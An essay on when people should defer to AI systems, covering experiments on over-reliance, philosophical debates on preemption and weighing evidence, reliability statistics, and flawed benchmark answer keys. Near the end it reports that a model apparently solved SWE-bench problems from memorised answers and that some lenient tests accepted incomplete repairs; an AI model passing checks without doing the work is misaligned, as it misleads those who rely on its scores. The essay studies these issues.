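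Participants with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for those without it, and their confidence did not clearly fall when more of the chatbot's answers were wrong. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgement followed the confidence that an AI system expressed, and stayed high after the system was removed. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice also makes people less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate. People seldom check what they feel sure of, so this confidence makes them less likely to notice the errors.

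In Shaw and Nave's experiments, participants who said they trusted AI followed more of the chatbot's wrong answers. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed effortful thinking, got more puzzles right when the chatbot was wrong. In the second experiment, people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often with a 30-second limit (72%) as without one (75%).

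### Seeing a machine fail

Other experiments have found the opposite tendency. In *Algorithm aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let people bet money on forecasts by either a statistical model or a person. One task was to predict how well business-school applicants would do as students. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than those who had not, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made similar mistakes.

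The main difference from Logg's experiments is that Dietvorst's participants saw the machine make mistakes. Logg's participants never learned how good the advice was, so they had only their general opinion of algorithms to go on. Their preference for the algorithm was also weaker when the alternative was their own estimate instead of a stranger's. Professional forecasters in national security gave the algorithm less weight than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. So aversion is most likely among people who have seen the machine go wrong or who think highly of their own judgement. Most people who ask a language model about something unfamiliar fit neither description, so they are among the most likely to favour its advice.

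Jones and colleagues tested what happens as people gain experience with a language model. In their first experiment, 123 students each had five conversations with a model and learned the right answer after each. For some students, the model argued for the right answer in all of the first four, for others in half of them, and for others in none. By the fourth conversation, the model that was always right won 95% of its disagreements with the students, while the one that was always wrong won 35%.

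The students had clearly learned from the model's record, but not enough. On the fifth question, about which they had been unsure, a model that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of them, when about 40% would have switched by chance. A good record was also risky, because after four correct answers the model persuaded students of a false one 96% of the time, although this figure comes from only 24 students.

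In other experiments, Jones and colleagues withheld the right answers, and the learning disappeared. Their overall figures show the contrast:

| | Persuaded by a model that had been right | Persuaded by a model that had been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Told the right answers | 67% | 21% |
| Not told | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, people followed a consistently wrong model at least as often as a consistently right one. They had talked with it for several minutes in all, on questions they felt sure about, and still found no usable sign that it was unreliable. The participants in the first two experiments were psychology students, and people usually get the puzzles wrong about half the time, so people who know a subject well might do better.

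In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each right answer and told them immediately whether they were right. Those who consulted the chatbot rejected 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 20% for those who got neither money nor feedback. Because the first group got both, the experiment can't show which of the two helped. Even with both, people accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

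Outside the laboratory, feedback is usually worse. Someone who follows a model's advice about diet or a career may wait years for the result, and even then can't tell how much the advice affected it. A question about history or a friend's motives may never have a settled answer. People therefore seldom get the experience that made Dietvorst's participants wary, and a machine can keep seeming reliable even if it isn't. Looking up a source could supply the missing feedback, but few people do it.

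### Losing the skill to notice

People might also notice fewer errors because they lose the knowledge needed to spot them. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students who used generative AI on mathematics problems spent less time on them and retained less knowledge. According to the paper, calculators, spreadsheets and search engines made such work faster without causing a similar decline. It suggests that students still had to do the reasoning with those tools but can hand it over to generative AI. The decline varied with age and supervision, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it.

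An expert losing a skill is different from a student never learning it. The most widely discussed evidence about experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI program can analyse the video and mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that introduced such a program at the end of 2021 and then carried out some examinations with it and some without.

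The team compared only colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before the program arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is about a fifth of the original rate, and it remained after the team adjusted for patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. The team suggests that they had become less attentive and less motivated when working without the program.

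The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, noted that the centres carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, counting those with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. Doctors who were nearly twice as busy might have found fewer adenomas even if they had lost no skill. The patients may also have differed in ways that the adjustment did not account for.

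Another reason for caution is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations done *with* AI, below the 28.4% they had achieved unaided before the program arrived. Randomised trials have generally found that such programs raise detection, so something else, such as the workload or the mix of patients, may have been lowering it in all examinations, with or without AI. Or the doctors may have lost so much skill that the program only partly made up for it. The published rates aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

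Shaw and Nave cite the study as evidence that repeatedly deferring to a program can erode a doctor's unaided performance, but a comparison of two periods can't establish that. Researchers could test it by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without the program for several months, then having both groups examine patients without it. Repeating the test some months later would show whether any lost skill came back.

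## Whether to replace one's own judgment or weigh it in

Unlike the researchers in the experiments on deference, someone who asks a machine a real question does not know which of its answers are wrong. If the machine's answer contradicts an opinion she already holds, she can replace her opinion with the answer, or she can treat the answer as strong evidence and weigh it against the evidence she already has. Philosophers first debated this choice in the case of human experts. The two sides disagree more about how confident she should be in her final answer than about what that answer should be.

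### What the rule asks for

Under the simple rule of deference, she takes over the machine's probability for a claim, or, if she knows something relevant that it doesn't, the probability it would give once it had her evidence too. When she can't give it that evidence, as with a program that accepts only a scan, she has to make the adjustment herself. Suppose an alarm means a 4% chance of cancer, and her family history is three times as common among people with the cancer as among people without it. If the history has no further connection with the program's score, she multiplies the odds by three:

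$$\frac{0.04}{0.96} \times 3 = \frac{1}{8}$$

Odds of 1 to 8 are a probability of about 11%.

The rule also fails if she applies it to every question, including questions about the expert. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) calls an expert *modest* if it is less than certain that its own opinions are the ones to follow. If it is 70% sure, the rule has her copy that 70% even on the supposition that the expert's opinions are the ones to follow, when she must be 100% sure that they are. An older repair has her adopt the opinions that the expert would hold if it made the same supposition. Dorst and colleagues show that this permits too much. Under the repaired rule, she can count as deferring to a forecaster who always gives the true one of two possibilities a 20% chance, because anyone who learns what the forecaster thinks can work out the truth from it, even though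 nobody would let such a forecaster bet for them.

Dorst and colleagues therefore define deference through decisions. A person defers to an expert if, whatever the decision, she would rather have it made with the expert's probabilities than with her own. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust:

$$E_{\text{hers}}(X \mid E_{\text{expert}}(X) \ge t) \ge t$$

Here $X$ is any quantity, such as tomorrow's rainfall, and $E$ is an estimate of it. If a person learns that the expert's estimate is at least $t$, her own estimate should be at least $t$ as well. She provably meets this condition exactly when she expects the expert's estimates to be more accurate than hers on every measure of accuracy in a broad class.

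Total Trust doesn't always require a person to adopt the expert's probability. *Local Trust*, a LessWrong post based on the same work, gives the example of Alice, a weather forecaster who is slightly overconfident when she puts the chance of rain at 75%. Someone who knows this moves to 70% on hearing Alice's forecast. For every decision about the weather, they would still rather let Alice decide than decide without a forecast, but they do best by hearing her forecast and correcting it.

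### The case for replacing

*Preemption* is the view that an authority's verdict should replace one's own reasons. Joseph Raz developed the idea for political authority, and Linda Zagzebski applied it to belief in a 2012 book. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger 2022) describes two demands that preemption makes of a person. She should adopt the authority's belief, or its degree of belief, when it differs from hers. She should also base her belief only on the fact that the authority holds it and no longer on her own reasons, though she needn't forget them.

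The main argument for preemption is the track-record argument. Suppose a machine is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions of some kind and a person is right on 70%, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 questions, they disagree on 320, of which the machine is right on 285 and the person on 35. If she always adopts the machine's answer, she gets 950 questions right. If she sticks to her own answer on a random fifth of the disagreements, she loses 57 right answers and gains 7, which leaves her with 900. On these assumptions, any compromise makes her less accurate unless she has some way of picking out the 35 disagreements where she is right.

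Critics of preemption, the view that a person should replace her own judgment with an authority's, say that she can sometimes tell when the authority is wrong. Jennifer Lackey has suggested deferring unless one is certain that the authority is wrong. In *To Preempt or Not to Preempt*, she argues that nobody should adopt a general policy of always adding an authority's reasons to their own or of always replacing their own. A defender of preemption can reply that if a person can reliably spot a certain kind of mistake, she is the better judge of those questions, so the machine was never her authority on them. This reply saves the principle but makes it much less useful, because she has to use her own judgment to work out where the machine is her authority.

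People who disagree with a machine often cannot tell whether its answer already takes their reasons into account. Jäger discusses a real case of this difficulty with a human expert. The philosopher Józef Bocheński, as a trainee pilot, calculated that he should fly a certain route at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, told him that 5,500 feet was enough and named a different course. When Bocheński asked why, the instructor got into his plane and took off. Bocheński eventually followed, though he could not tell whether the instructor had considered the reasons behind his calculation.

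Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann, who defend preemption, allow an exception where a layperson's method of checking is at least as good as the authority's. Suppose an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, but a layperson looks up on a clear night and can't see it. Constantin and Grundmann say that the question is then no longer in the astronomer's domain. Jäger objects that the same would be true if the layperson did see the comet, so the astronomer would lose her authority on the question when her prediction proved correct.

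Lackey also worries about people who grew up among extremists and learned to regard the wrong leaders as authorities. Preemption seems to require them to keep believing those leaders. Jäger answers that a leader who isn't in fact better informed isn't an authority, so preemption doesn't apply, though he admits this doesn't help followers who can't tell the difference.

### How sure to be after a disagreement

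The *total evidence view* holds that she should weigh the authority's verdict together with her own reasons. Lackey, Jäger and Katherine Dormandy have all defended versions of it. In the example above, the chance that the machine is right, given that the two disagree, is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.30}{0.95 \times 0.30 + 0.05 \times 0.70} = \frac{0.285}{0.320} \approx 0.89$$

So weighing leads her to the same answer as replacing, but she should be 89% sure of it instead of 95%. When she and the machine agree, she should be 98% sure. Both policies make her right 95% of the time overall, so they look the same in the track-record argument, which is based only on how often she is right and not on how sure she should be.

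The difference can still change what she does. Suppose the answer is a diagnosis, and an operation is worth its risks only if the diagnosis is at least 92% likely. A doctor who replaces her judgment with the machine's will operate. If she instead weighs the machine's judgment with her own, she arrives at 89% and orders another test. By the standard of Dorst and colleagues, a doctor who does this doesn't fully defer to the machine, since there is a decision she would rather make herself.

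Replacing one's own judgment and weighing it in differ most when the person is nearly as good as the machine. Jäger says that we wouldn't normally call someone who is right 80% of the time an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. If their errors are independent, the more accurate one is right in only 53% of their disagreements, so the other would be badly overconfident in adopting that person's 80% confidence when they disagree.

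All of these figures hold only if the person's and the machine's errors are independent, which is unlikely if both learned from the same textbooks. The next table keeps the machine's accuracy at 95% and the person's at 70%, but varies how often the person is wrong on the questions the machine gets wrong.

| She is wrong on this share of the machine's errors | Machine is right when they disagree | Both are right when they agree |
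|---|---|---|
| 30% (independent errors) | 89% | 98% |
| 60% | 93% | 96% |
| 72% | 95% | 95% |
| 100% | 100% | 93% |

If she shares 72% of the machine's errors, she disagrees with it on 28% of the questions it gets wrong and on 28% of those it gets right. Her disagreement is then no sign of an error, so preemption gives exactly the right confidence. If she shares all of the machine's errors, her disagreement should even make her *more* sure of its answer, because she disagrees only when it is right.

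The last row is also a problem for an argument of Dormandy's, which Jäger reports. Dormandy holds that an authority's verdict and a person's own reason for a claim support it better together than the verdict does alone, as long as the two are consistent, logically independent and don't make each other less likely. In the last row, the person shares all the machine's errors. The verdict and her opinion make each other more likely, yet her agreement lowers the claim's probability from 95% to 93%.

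Defenders of preemption also warn against double counting, which happens when a person adds in a reason that the authority has already used. Jäger replies that "the authority believes this partly because of $r$" is a different reason from $r$ itself, so the person may use both. But $r$ may still add nothing once she knows the authority's verdict. Her own opinion is worth weighing in only if it changes the probability of the claim once she knows the machine's answer. Anyone with old cases and their outcomes can check this by comparing how often the person disagreed with the machine when it was wrong and when it was right.

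She may also be unsure how good the machine is. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that it is right 95% of the time and a 20% chance that it does no better than a coin toss. Its expected accuracy is then 86%, and if its errors are independent of hers, she should be only 72% sure of its answer when they disagree. The policy of replacing her judgment does not account for this doubt unless it applies only to authorities she is certain of.

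### The broken leg

A person who is right 70% of the time is guessing on some questions, and on a few she may know something that settles the matter. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). An equation gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. If the family doctor then mentions that the professor has just broken his leg, any sensible person would disregard the equation's prediction.

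The equation gives odds of 9 to 1 that someone will go to the cinema. Suppose a freshly broken leg is 100 times as common among people who stay in as among people who go out. Learning that the person has one changes the odds to 9 to 100, a probability of about 8%. If a machine is right 95% of the time, the odds that its answer is right are 19 to 1, so its user needs independent evidence stronger than 19 to 1 before reversing that answer. The broken leg is strong enough at 100 to 1, but a general feeling that the answer looks wrong rarely is.

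Meehl did not mean the example to justify overruling equations in general. His book compared clinicians' predictions with statistical ones, and the statistical ones did at least as well in nearly every comparison. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) reviewed 136 such studies and found clinicians clearly better in only eight. The clinicians did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person, although one would expect an interview to reveal unusual facts such as a broken leg.

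People in ordinary jobs also seem to find too many exceptions. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for job applicants but let managers overrule it. The managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, which would be surprising if they had overruled the test because they knew something important.

In the earlier example, a person who overrules the machine in 50 of the 320 disagreements does better than the machine alone only if she is right in more than 25 of those 50. She is right in only 35 of the 320, so she has to find most of those cases while raising few false objections. A sensible precaution is to let her override the machine only because of a specific fact that she can name and has good reason to think it lacked. This rule would allow an override in Meehl's broken-leg case but exclude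 most hunches.

### Lange's four exceptions

Lange rejects preemption for AI because he thinks opacity makes the standard objections to preemption stronger. A machine's general success can lead users to assume that it has already considered their reasons. It doesn't hesitate or show self-doubt, so users don't see the signs that would make them question a human expert. If the machine gives no reasons, a doctor who sets aside her own reasons and defers to it is left without any.

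He proposes a total evidence view in which the machine's output contributes to a person's reasons without replacing them. In practice, she withholds or revisits deference if any of four conditions holds:

- *Domain mismatch.* The claim lies outside the domain in which people have validated the machine.
- *Reliability undermining.* There is evidence that the machine is systematically biased or keeps making errors.
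- *Conflicting authority.* A comparably reliable person or machine disagrees.
- *Novel evidence.* The user has independent reasons that the machine plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise, she defers.

This is hard to distinguish from preemption with exceptions. When the person who is right 70% of the time disagrees with the 95% machine on an ordinary question, none of the four conditions applies: the question is within the machine's domain, the machine's record is good, she isn't comparably reliable, and she has no new evidence, just her own reading of the same facts. So under Lange's procedure she should defer. If that means adopting the machine's 95%, her own reasoning contributes nothing, just as under preemption. If she really weighed her total evidence, she would be 89% confident in the machine's answer. Lange calls his account "partial aggregation", but the procedure aggregates only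 when one of the exceptions applies.

Defenders of preemption also allow many of the same exceptions. Zagzebski discusses a doctor whose advice has always been sound but who one day tells a patient to take 4,000 pills. Jäger says the patient should stop treating the doctor as an authority. Grundmann lets a layperson reject an authority's claim when other authorities disagree, when the reasoning contains a logical mistake, or when the claim has false implications in another field. Grundmann's first exception is very close to Lange's condition about conflicting authority.

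The remaining difference is that Lange's user must keep thinking about the question even when she ends up deferring, because someone who has put her own reasons aside won't notice that the machine lacked one of them. Lange hopes this will also slow the loss of skill that can come with relying on machines. That is plausible, but he doesn't test it.

The condition about novel evidence also needs to be more precise. Since the user can't see how an opaque machine reached its answer, she can nearly always find it plausible that the machine didn't use something relevant. A stubborn user could therefore avoid ever deferring, and a timid one could assume that the machine used all the relevant evidence. Lange suggests giving the machine the evidence and asking again, which is a better test when the machine can take that evidence as input. He concedes that few current systems would meet his conditions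 for authority, though he thinks carefully validated medical imaging programs come close.

### What happens when people do the weighing

In theory, a person who correctly weighs a machine's answer with her own evidence should do at least as well as the machine alone. But people often weigh it badly. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, a machine alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

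People and machines together tended to do better than either alone when people were the stronger of the two, but worse than the machine alone when the machine was stronger. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the machine 73% and the combination 69%. In another, on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the machine 73% and the combination 90%. People who are good at a task probably also have a better idea of when the machine is wrong.

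The comparison slightly understates how well combinations of human and machine performed, because the better of two measured scores is likely to have been raised by chance. The experiments also date from 2020 to 2023, so few of them involved language models like today's. But the loss from combining was larger, about half a standard deviation, when the machine was better than the human, and that is more common now than it was then.

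In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) had 180 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their assessments. The predictions did not improve them on average, although the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' probabilities with those implied by Bayes' theorem. They found that the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgments when the two were correlated. The second mistake amounts to using the first row of the table above when a lower row applies. The team concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually better to assign each case to either the AI or a radiologist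 than to have a radiologist use the AI's prediction.

Dividing the work between radiologists and AI did well in MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial that randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary screening or screening with AI. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, a program scored the mammograms, and one radiologist read those with low scores while two read those with high scores. The radiologists could also see the program's marks. Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other, and that radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. Results published in *The Lancet* in 2026 showed that 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women came to light between screenings in the AI group, compared with 1.76 in the other. This is good evidence that the new arrangement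 was no worse, but not that it was better. The trial can't separate the benefit of sorting the cases from the benefit of the marks.

Trials of language models in diagnosis have also found that doctors add little to the machine's score. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases, and those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, compared with 74% for those without. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Selin Everett and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, got a better result with 70 clinicians and a system designed for collaboration. The clinicians averaged 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% using ordinary resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from the clinicians' score in either order. The better design helped clinicians use the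 AI's advice, but there was no sign that their input improved on the AI's own score. However, written cases leave out most of what a doctor learns in the room with a patient, so they give her little chance to notice a "broken leg", a decisive fact that the machine lacks.

Chess once seemed to show that people could add something to a stronger machine. In 2005, two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mixture of players and computers, finishing ahead of grandmasters with machines of their own. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, credited their skill in managing the programs. Programs have improved enormously since then. Players in correspondence chess, who have days for each move and may use any program they like, now draw nearly every game in their world championship finals. So many draws leave little room for human skill to show, though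 they don't prove that the players contribute nothing.

### Whether a machine can be an authority

Preemption and its rivals are views about authorities, so some philosophers ask whether a machine can be one. Rico Hauswald thinks it can. Bell (2026) reports in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that Hauswald defines an authority as anything that gives strong enough indications of the truth that a person should adopt the belief they suggest. This definition avoids having to settle whether machines have beliefs or intentions. Bell objects that it would also make a tree an authority on its own age, since anyone can learn its age by counting the rings.

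In *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), Ferrario and colleagues take the opposite side. They argue that expertise requires a relation to understanding that AI systems don't have and intellectual abilities that they don't show. They allow that a person who has successfully made an AI system part of her own thinking can form a hybrid with it, and that this hybrid can be both an expert and an authority. On this view, people should ask whether to trust the radiologist and her program together, rather than the program alone. The idea is attractive where the person contributes something, but Vaccaro's results suggest that the hybrid is often less accurate than the machine alone. A patient who wanted the best chance of a correct answer might therefore have reason to rely on the machine, even if only the hybrid is an authority.

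Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater (2024) make a different objection in *ChatGPT is bullshit*. They use "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, for speech produced without concern for whether it is true. They argue that a language model generates likely text, so its false statements are neither lies nor misperceptions, and its true statements are produced with the same lack of concern for truth. This is a good reason not to give a model the benefit of the doubt that people give a sincere speaker. It is a weaker reason to ignore a measured record of accuracy, since people rely on thermometers, which have no concern for truth either. The objection also applies much less to a program such as REDMOD, which its developers built to separate cancer from non-cancer and which produces only a risk score.

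Bell doubts that redefining authority will help anyone decide what to believe. He proposes treating a machine as if it were a human witness or adviser whenever the two are alike in the respects that matter to the question. Someone deciding which of two AI systems to rely on can use the kinds of evidence that Goldman lists for human experts, because these bear on whether any source, human or machine, is right. The comparison fails where the answer depends on something that machines lack, such as sincerity or having to live with the consequences of a mistake. Bell's approach seems the most practical, because the 89% in the earlier example depends on how often the machine is right and on which questions, not on whether we call it an instrument or an authority.

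### Right without understanding

A person can be right to defer and still miss out on understanding. Jäger describes understanding as grasping how the parts of a subject fit together, including which reasons support a claim and how strongly. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), he calls preemption a "Hobbesian approach" and argues that it gives problematic results. His alternative is a Socratic authority, who may not know the answer but can help someone see which of her reasons are good. Teachers usually want their pupils to gain this kind of understanding. A pupil who crosses out her working and copies the answer from the back of the book has a true belief, but she'll be no better at the next problem.

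She can still believe the book's answer instead of her own, and go back over her working to find the mistake. Preemption allows this, since Zagzebski says that replacing one's reasons doesn't mean ignoring them. Jäger doubts that people can take a reason to be good while giving it no role in what they believe. But people seem to do something similar when they accept a calculator's result and then look for the slip in their own arithmetic.

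Some philosophers propose a principle of *epistemic heed* to replace Bostrom's principle of deference. Under this principle, people should use their own reason as much as possible while paying careful attention to a superintelligence's opinion whenever possible. A person first works out her own view, then tries to understand the reasons and data behind the machine's. She compares the two and leans towards the machine's view where the machine is clearly superior. The motive is the Aristotelian idea that exercising practical judgment is part of living well, and that people lose the ability if they stop practising. One objection is that this thinking is wasted effort if the machine is right anyway. Supporters answer that people still walk to places they could drive to, because getting there quickly isn't the only thing they want.

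That answer is convincing where a person values the exercise and has the time for it. It is less convincing for a patient in an emergency department, who doesn't benefit from the doctor's practice if it delays treatment. The trial by Everett and colleagues is somewhat reassuring, because clinicians who formed their own opinion first scored about as well as those who saw the AI's first. But the principle doesn't settle the hardest cases. To decide how confident to be after a disagreement, a person still needs to know how far her errors overlap with the machine's. The principle also requires her to understand the machine's reasons, which she can't do when a risk score comes from 40 measurements of texture or a chess move depends on millions of rejected lines.

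## What a track record can and cannot show

Anyone deciding whether to side with a machine needs an estimate of how often it is right, which usually comes from its track record. The estimate works like an opinion poll. Suppose a hospital checks a program on 1,000 cases picked at random from those it handles, and the program is right on 950. Its accuracy on all such cases is then very probably within a percentage point or two of 95%. This method doesn't require knowing how the program works, so it is especially useful for opaque machines.

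A track record, like a poll, can mislead if it draws on the wrong sample, and Lange's condition about domain mismatch guards against this. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) describes the same problem in ordinary software. An operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and Littlewood knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one setting from tests in another.

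He adds that the cautious course for safety-critical software is to treat a program as new after every repair, because a repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it removed. This standard is hard for AI models to meet because developers replace them every few months. Someone who has used a chatbot for two years may have only a few weeks' experience of the current version.

### How many clean cases are enough

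Suppose people have checked $n$ of a machine's answers and found no mistakes. Its error rate $p$ could still be above zero, since a machine that errs once in a thousand answers will usually get the first hundred right. If the cases are independent, the chance of a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians conventionally rule out any error rate that would make the record less than 5% likely, so the highest rate still allowed satisfies

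$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{which gives} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 in the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With 95% confidence, 300 cases without a mistake show that the error rate is below 1 in 100, and 3,000 show that it is below 1 in 1,000. If there is one mistake, it takes about 4,700 cases to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

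Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of this rule when many were reporting keyhole operations without a death. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss the example of a new X-ray dye. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the rule puts the risk at no more than 1.8%. But the old dye caused serious reactions in only 0.15% of patients, so the new one could still be twelve times as dangerous.

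The rule also assumes that the cases are independent. If a scan program fails on one make of scanner, 3,000 scans read without error at a hospital that uses another make would not reveal that fault.

Testing is not a practical way to confirm very low error rates. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a flight-control program that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. They calculate that a program that just met this standard would run for over a million years, on average, before its first failure. With ten thousand copies running side by side, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear. Testers must also decide whether each output is right, which can take longer than producing it.

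Waiting for faults to appear doesn't work much better. Littlewood cites a study of large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear about once in 5,000 years of running. A program can therefore have many such faults and still run for a long time without failing.

The $3/n$ figure is an upper limit, and the most likely rate may be much lower. Winkler and colleagues show how much earlier knowledge can lower that limit. If doctors expected the new dye to be about as safe as the old one, and were 95% sure that its risk was below 0.75%, then after 167 clean cases they could be 95% sure that it was below 0.11%. The same reasoning could apply to a new version of a familiar program. It helps less with a machine unlike any before it, because the lower figure comes mostly from the doctors' expectations and only partly from the 167 patients.

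### Claims that never enter the record

A track record contains only claims that someone could check. Suppose people can check 80% of a machine's claims and find that 0.1% of those are wrong. If $e$ is the error rate among the rest, the overall error rate is

$$0.8 \times 0.001 + 0.2 \times e$$

Since $e$ can be anything from 0 to 1, the overall rate lies between 0.08% and about 20%. Checking more claims of the same kind doesn't narrow this range, because it gives no direct evidence about $e$. Even if people could check 99% of the claims, the overall rate could be as high as 1.1%, eleven times the rate in the record.

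The worst case is unlikely, because a machine that is nearly always right where people can check is probably often right elsewhere. How often depends on why people can't check its other claims. If the answers are locked in a private archive, there is no reason to expect more mistakes. But if nobody knows the answers, developers can't use them to correct the machine in training, so its error rate may well be higher.

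In mathematics, the need to check answers shapes the track record. Answers to FrontierMath problems must be short computer programs that return, for instance, a whole number, so that a computer can grade them. Most research mathematics consists of proofs, and Epoch AI calls checking proofs in ordinary language "extremely labor intensive", so it requires proofs in Lean for its Erdős problems.

Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes how experts met at Harvard for two days to grade proofs written by AI. Grading a typical proof takes half a year or more. The experts accepted proofs with minor, easily fixed flaws, but some answers were borderline, so the final scores were slightly uncertain.

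Some errors are also missing from the record because nobody noticed them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for a drug's serious side effects before reporting none. If checkers catch only half of a machine's mistakes, 3,000 apparently clean cases show only that its error rate is below 1 in 500, which is twice the limit that would apply if they caught every mistake.

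*Missing data as data* makes a similar point about burglaries. If 99% of a city's population say whether they have had a burglary and none has, burglaries there must be rare, but if only 10% answer, there could still be many. A shortage of complaints about a chatbot is more like the second case, because most people who believed a wrong answer don't know they have anything to report.

### When the machine is better than the answer key

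Doctors' later diagnoses supplied the right answers for testing REDMOD. For most tests of language models, people write the answer key in advance, and it contains mistakes. Those mistakes hardly matter while a model makes many more than the key does, but they matter a great deal once it makes fewer.

Suppose the answer key is wrong on 5% of questions and the machine on 1%, and their mistakes are independent. The machine will score about 94%, and about five in six of its answers marked wrong will be right. A machine that made no mistakes would score 95%, while one that had learned the key's mistakes could score 100%. Near the top, a higher score can therefore reflect the key's mistakes rather than greater accuracy.

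FrontierMath had far more errors than this, although expert mathematicians had written and vetted its problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that the corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338. If each of these errors had made the recorded answer wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 58% on the old version.

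Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports Epoch's finding that the corrections raised scores but left the models' ranking much the same. A faulty answer key can therefore still show which of two machines is better, as long as its errors lower both scores about equally. But it is a poor guide to how often either machine is right, which is what someone deciding whether to defer needs to know.

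The corrected set is also small. Epoch keeps 41 of the 43 hardest problems private for testing, so GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6% means 40 correct answers out of 41. One mistake in 41 is still compatible with an error rate as high as 11% on problems of this kind.

SWE-bench Verified, a programming test made up of 500 real problems from public software projects, had similar faults. A model solves a problem if its repair passes automatic tests that are hidden from it. Three experts had reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the collection in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had often failed. At least six engineers examined each of these problems, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

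Many of the tests rejected correct repairs. In one problem, they accepted only repairs with a function called `get_annotation`, a name the instructions never mentioned. In another, the instructions described only one fault, but the tests checked for three.

The flawed problems make up about 16% of the collection, so a good programmer with no inside knowledge might not have been able to score much above 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%. OpenAI also found signs that models had seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible to solve from the instructions. On one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a setting that the software's developers introduced only in a later version. A track record has to consist of questions whose answers the machine hasn't seen, and a test built from public material can't guarantee that.

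OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public problems are broken. Yet models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%, so they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. One reason is that some tests accepted incomplete repairs, a fault engineers found in 9.4% of all the problems. So errors in an answer key can raise a machine's score as well as lower it.

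OpenAI has an interest in explaining away its models' failures, and its first audit examined only problems that a model had often failed. Such an audit is likely to find tests that are too strict and miss those that are too lenient. The second audit did look for lenient tests, and the company's withdrawal of its own recommendation counts in its favour.

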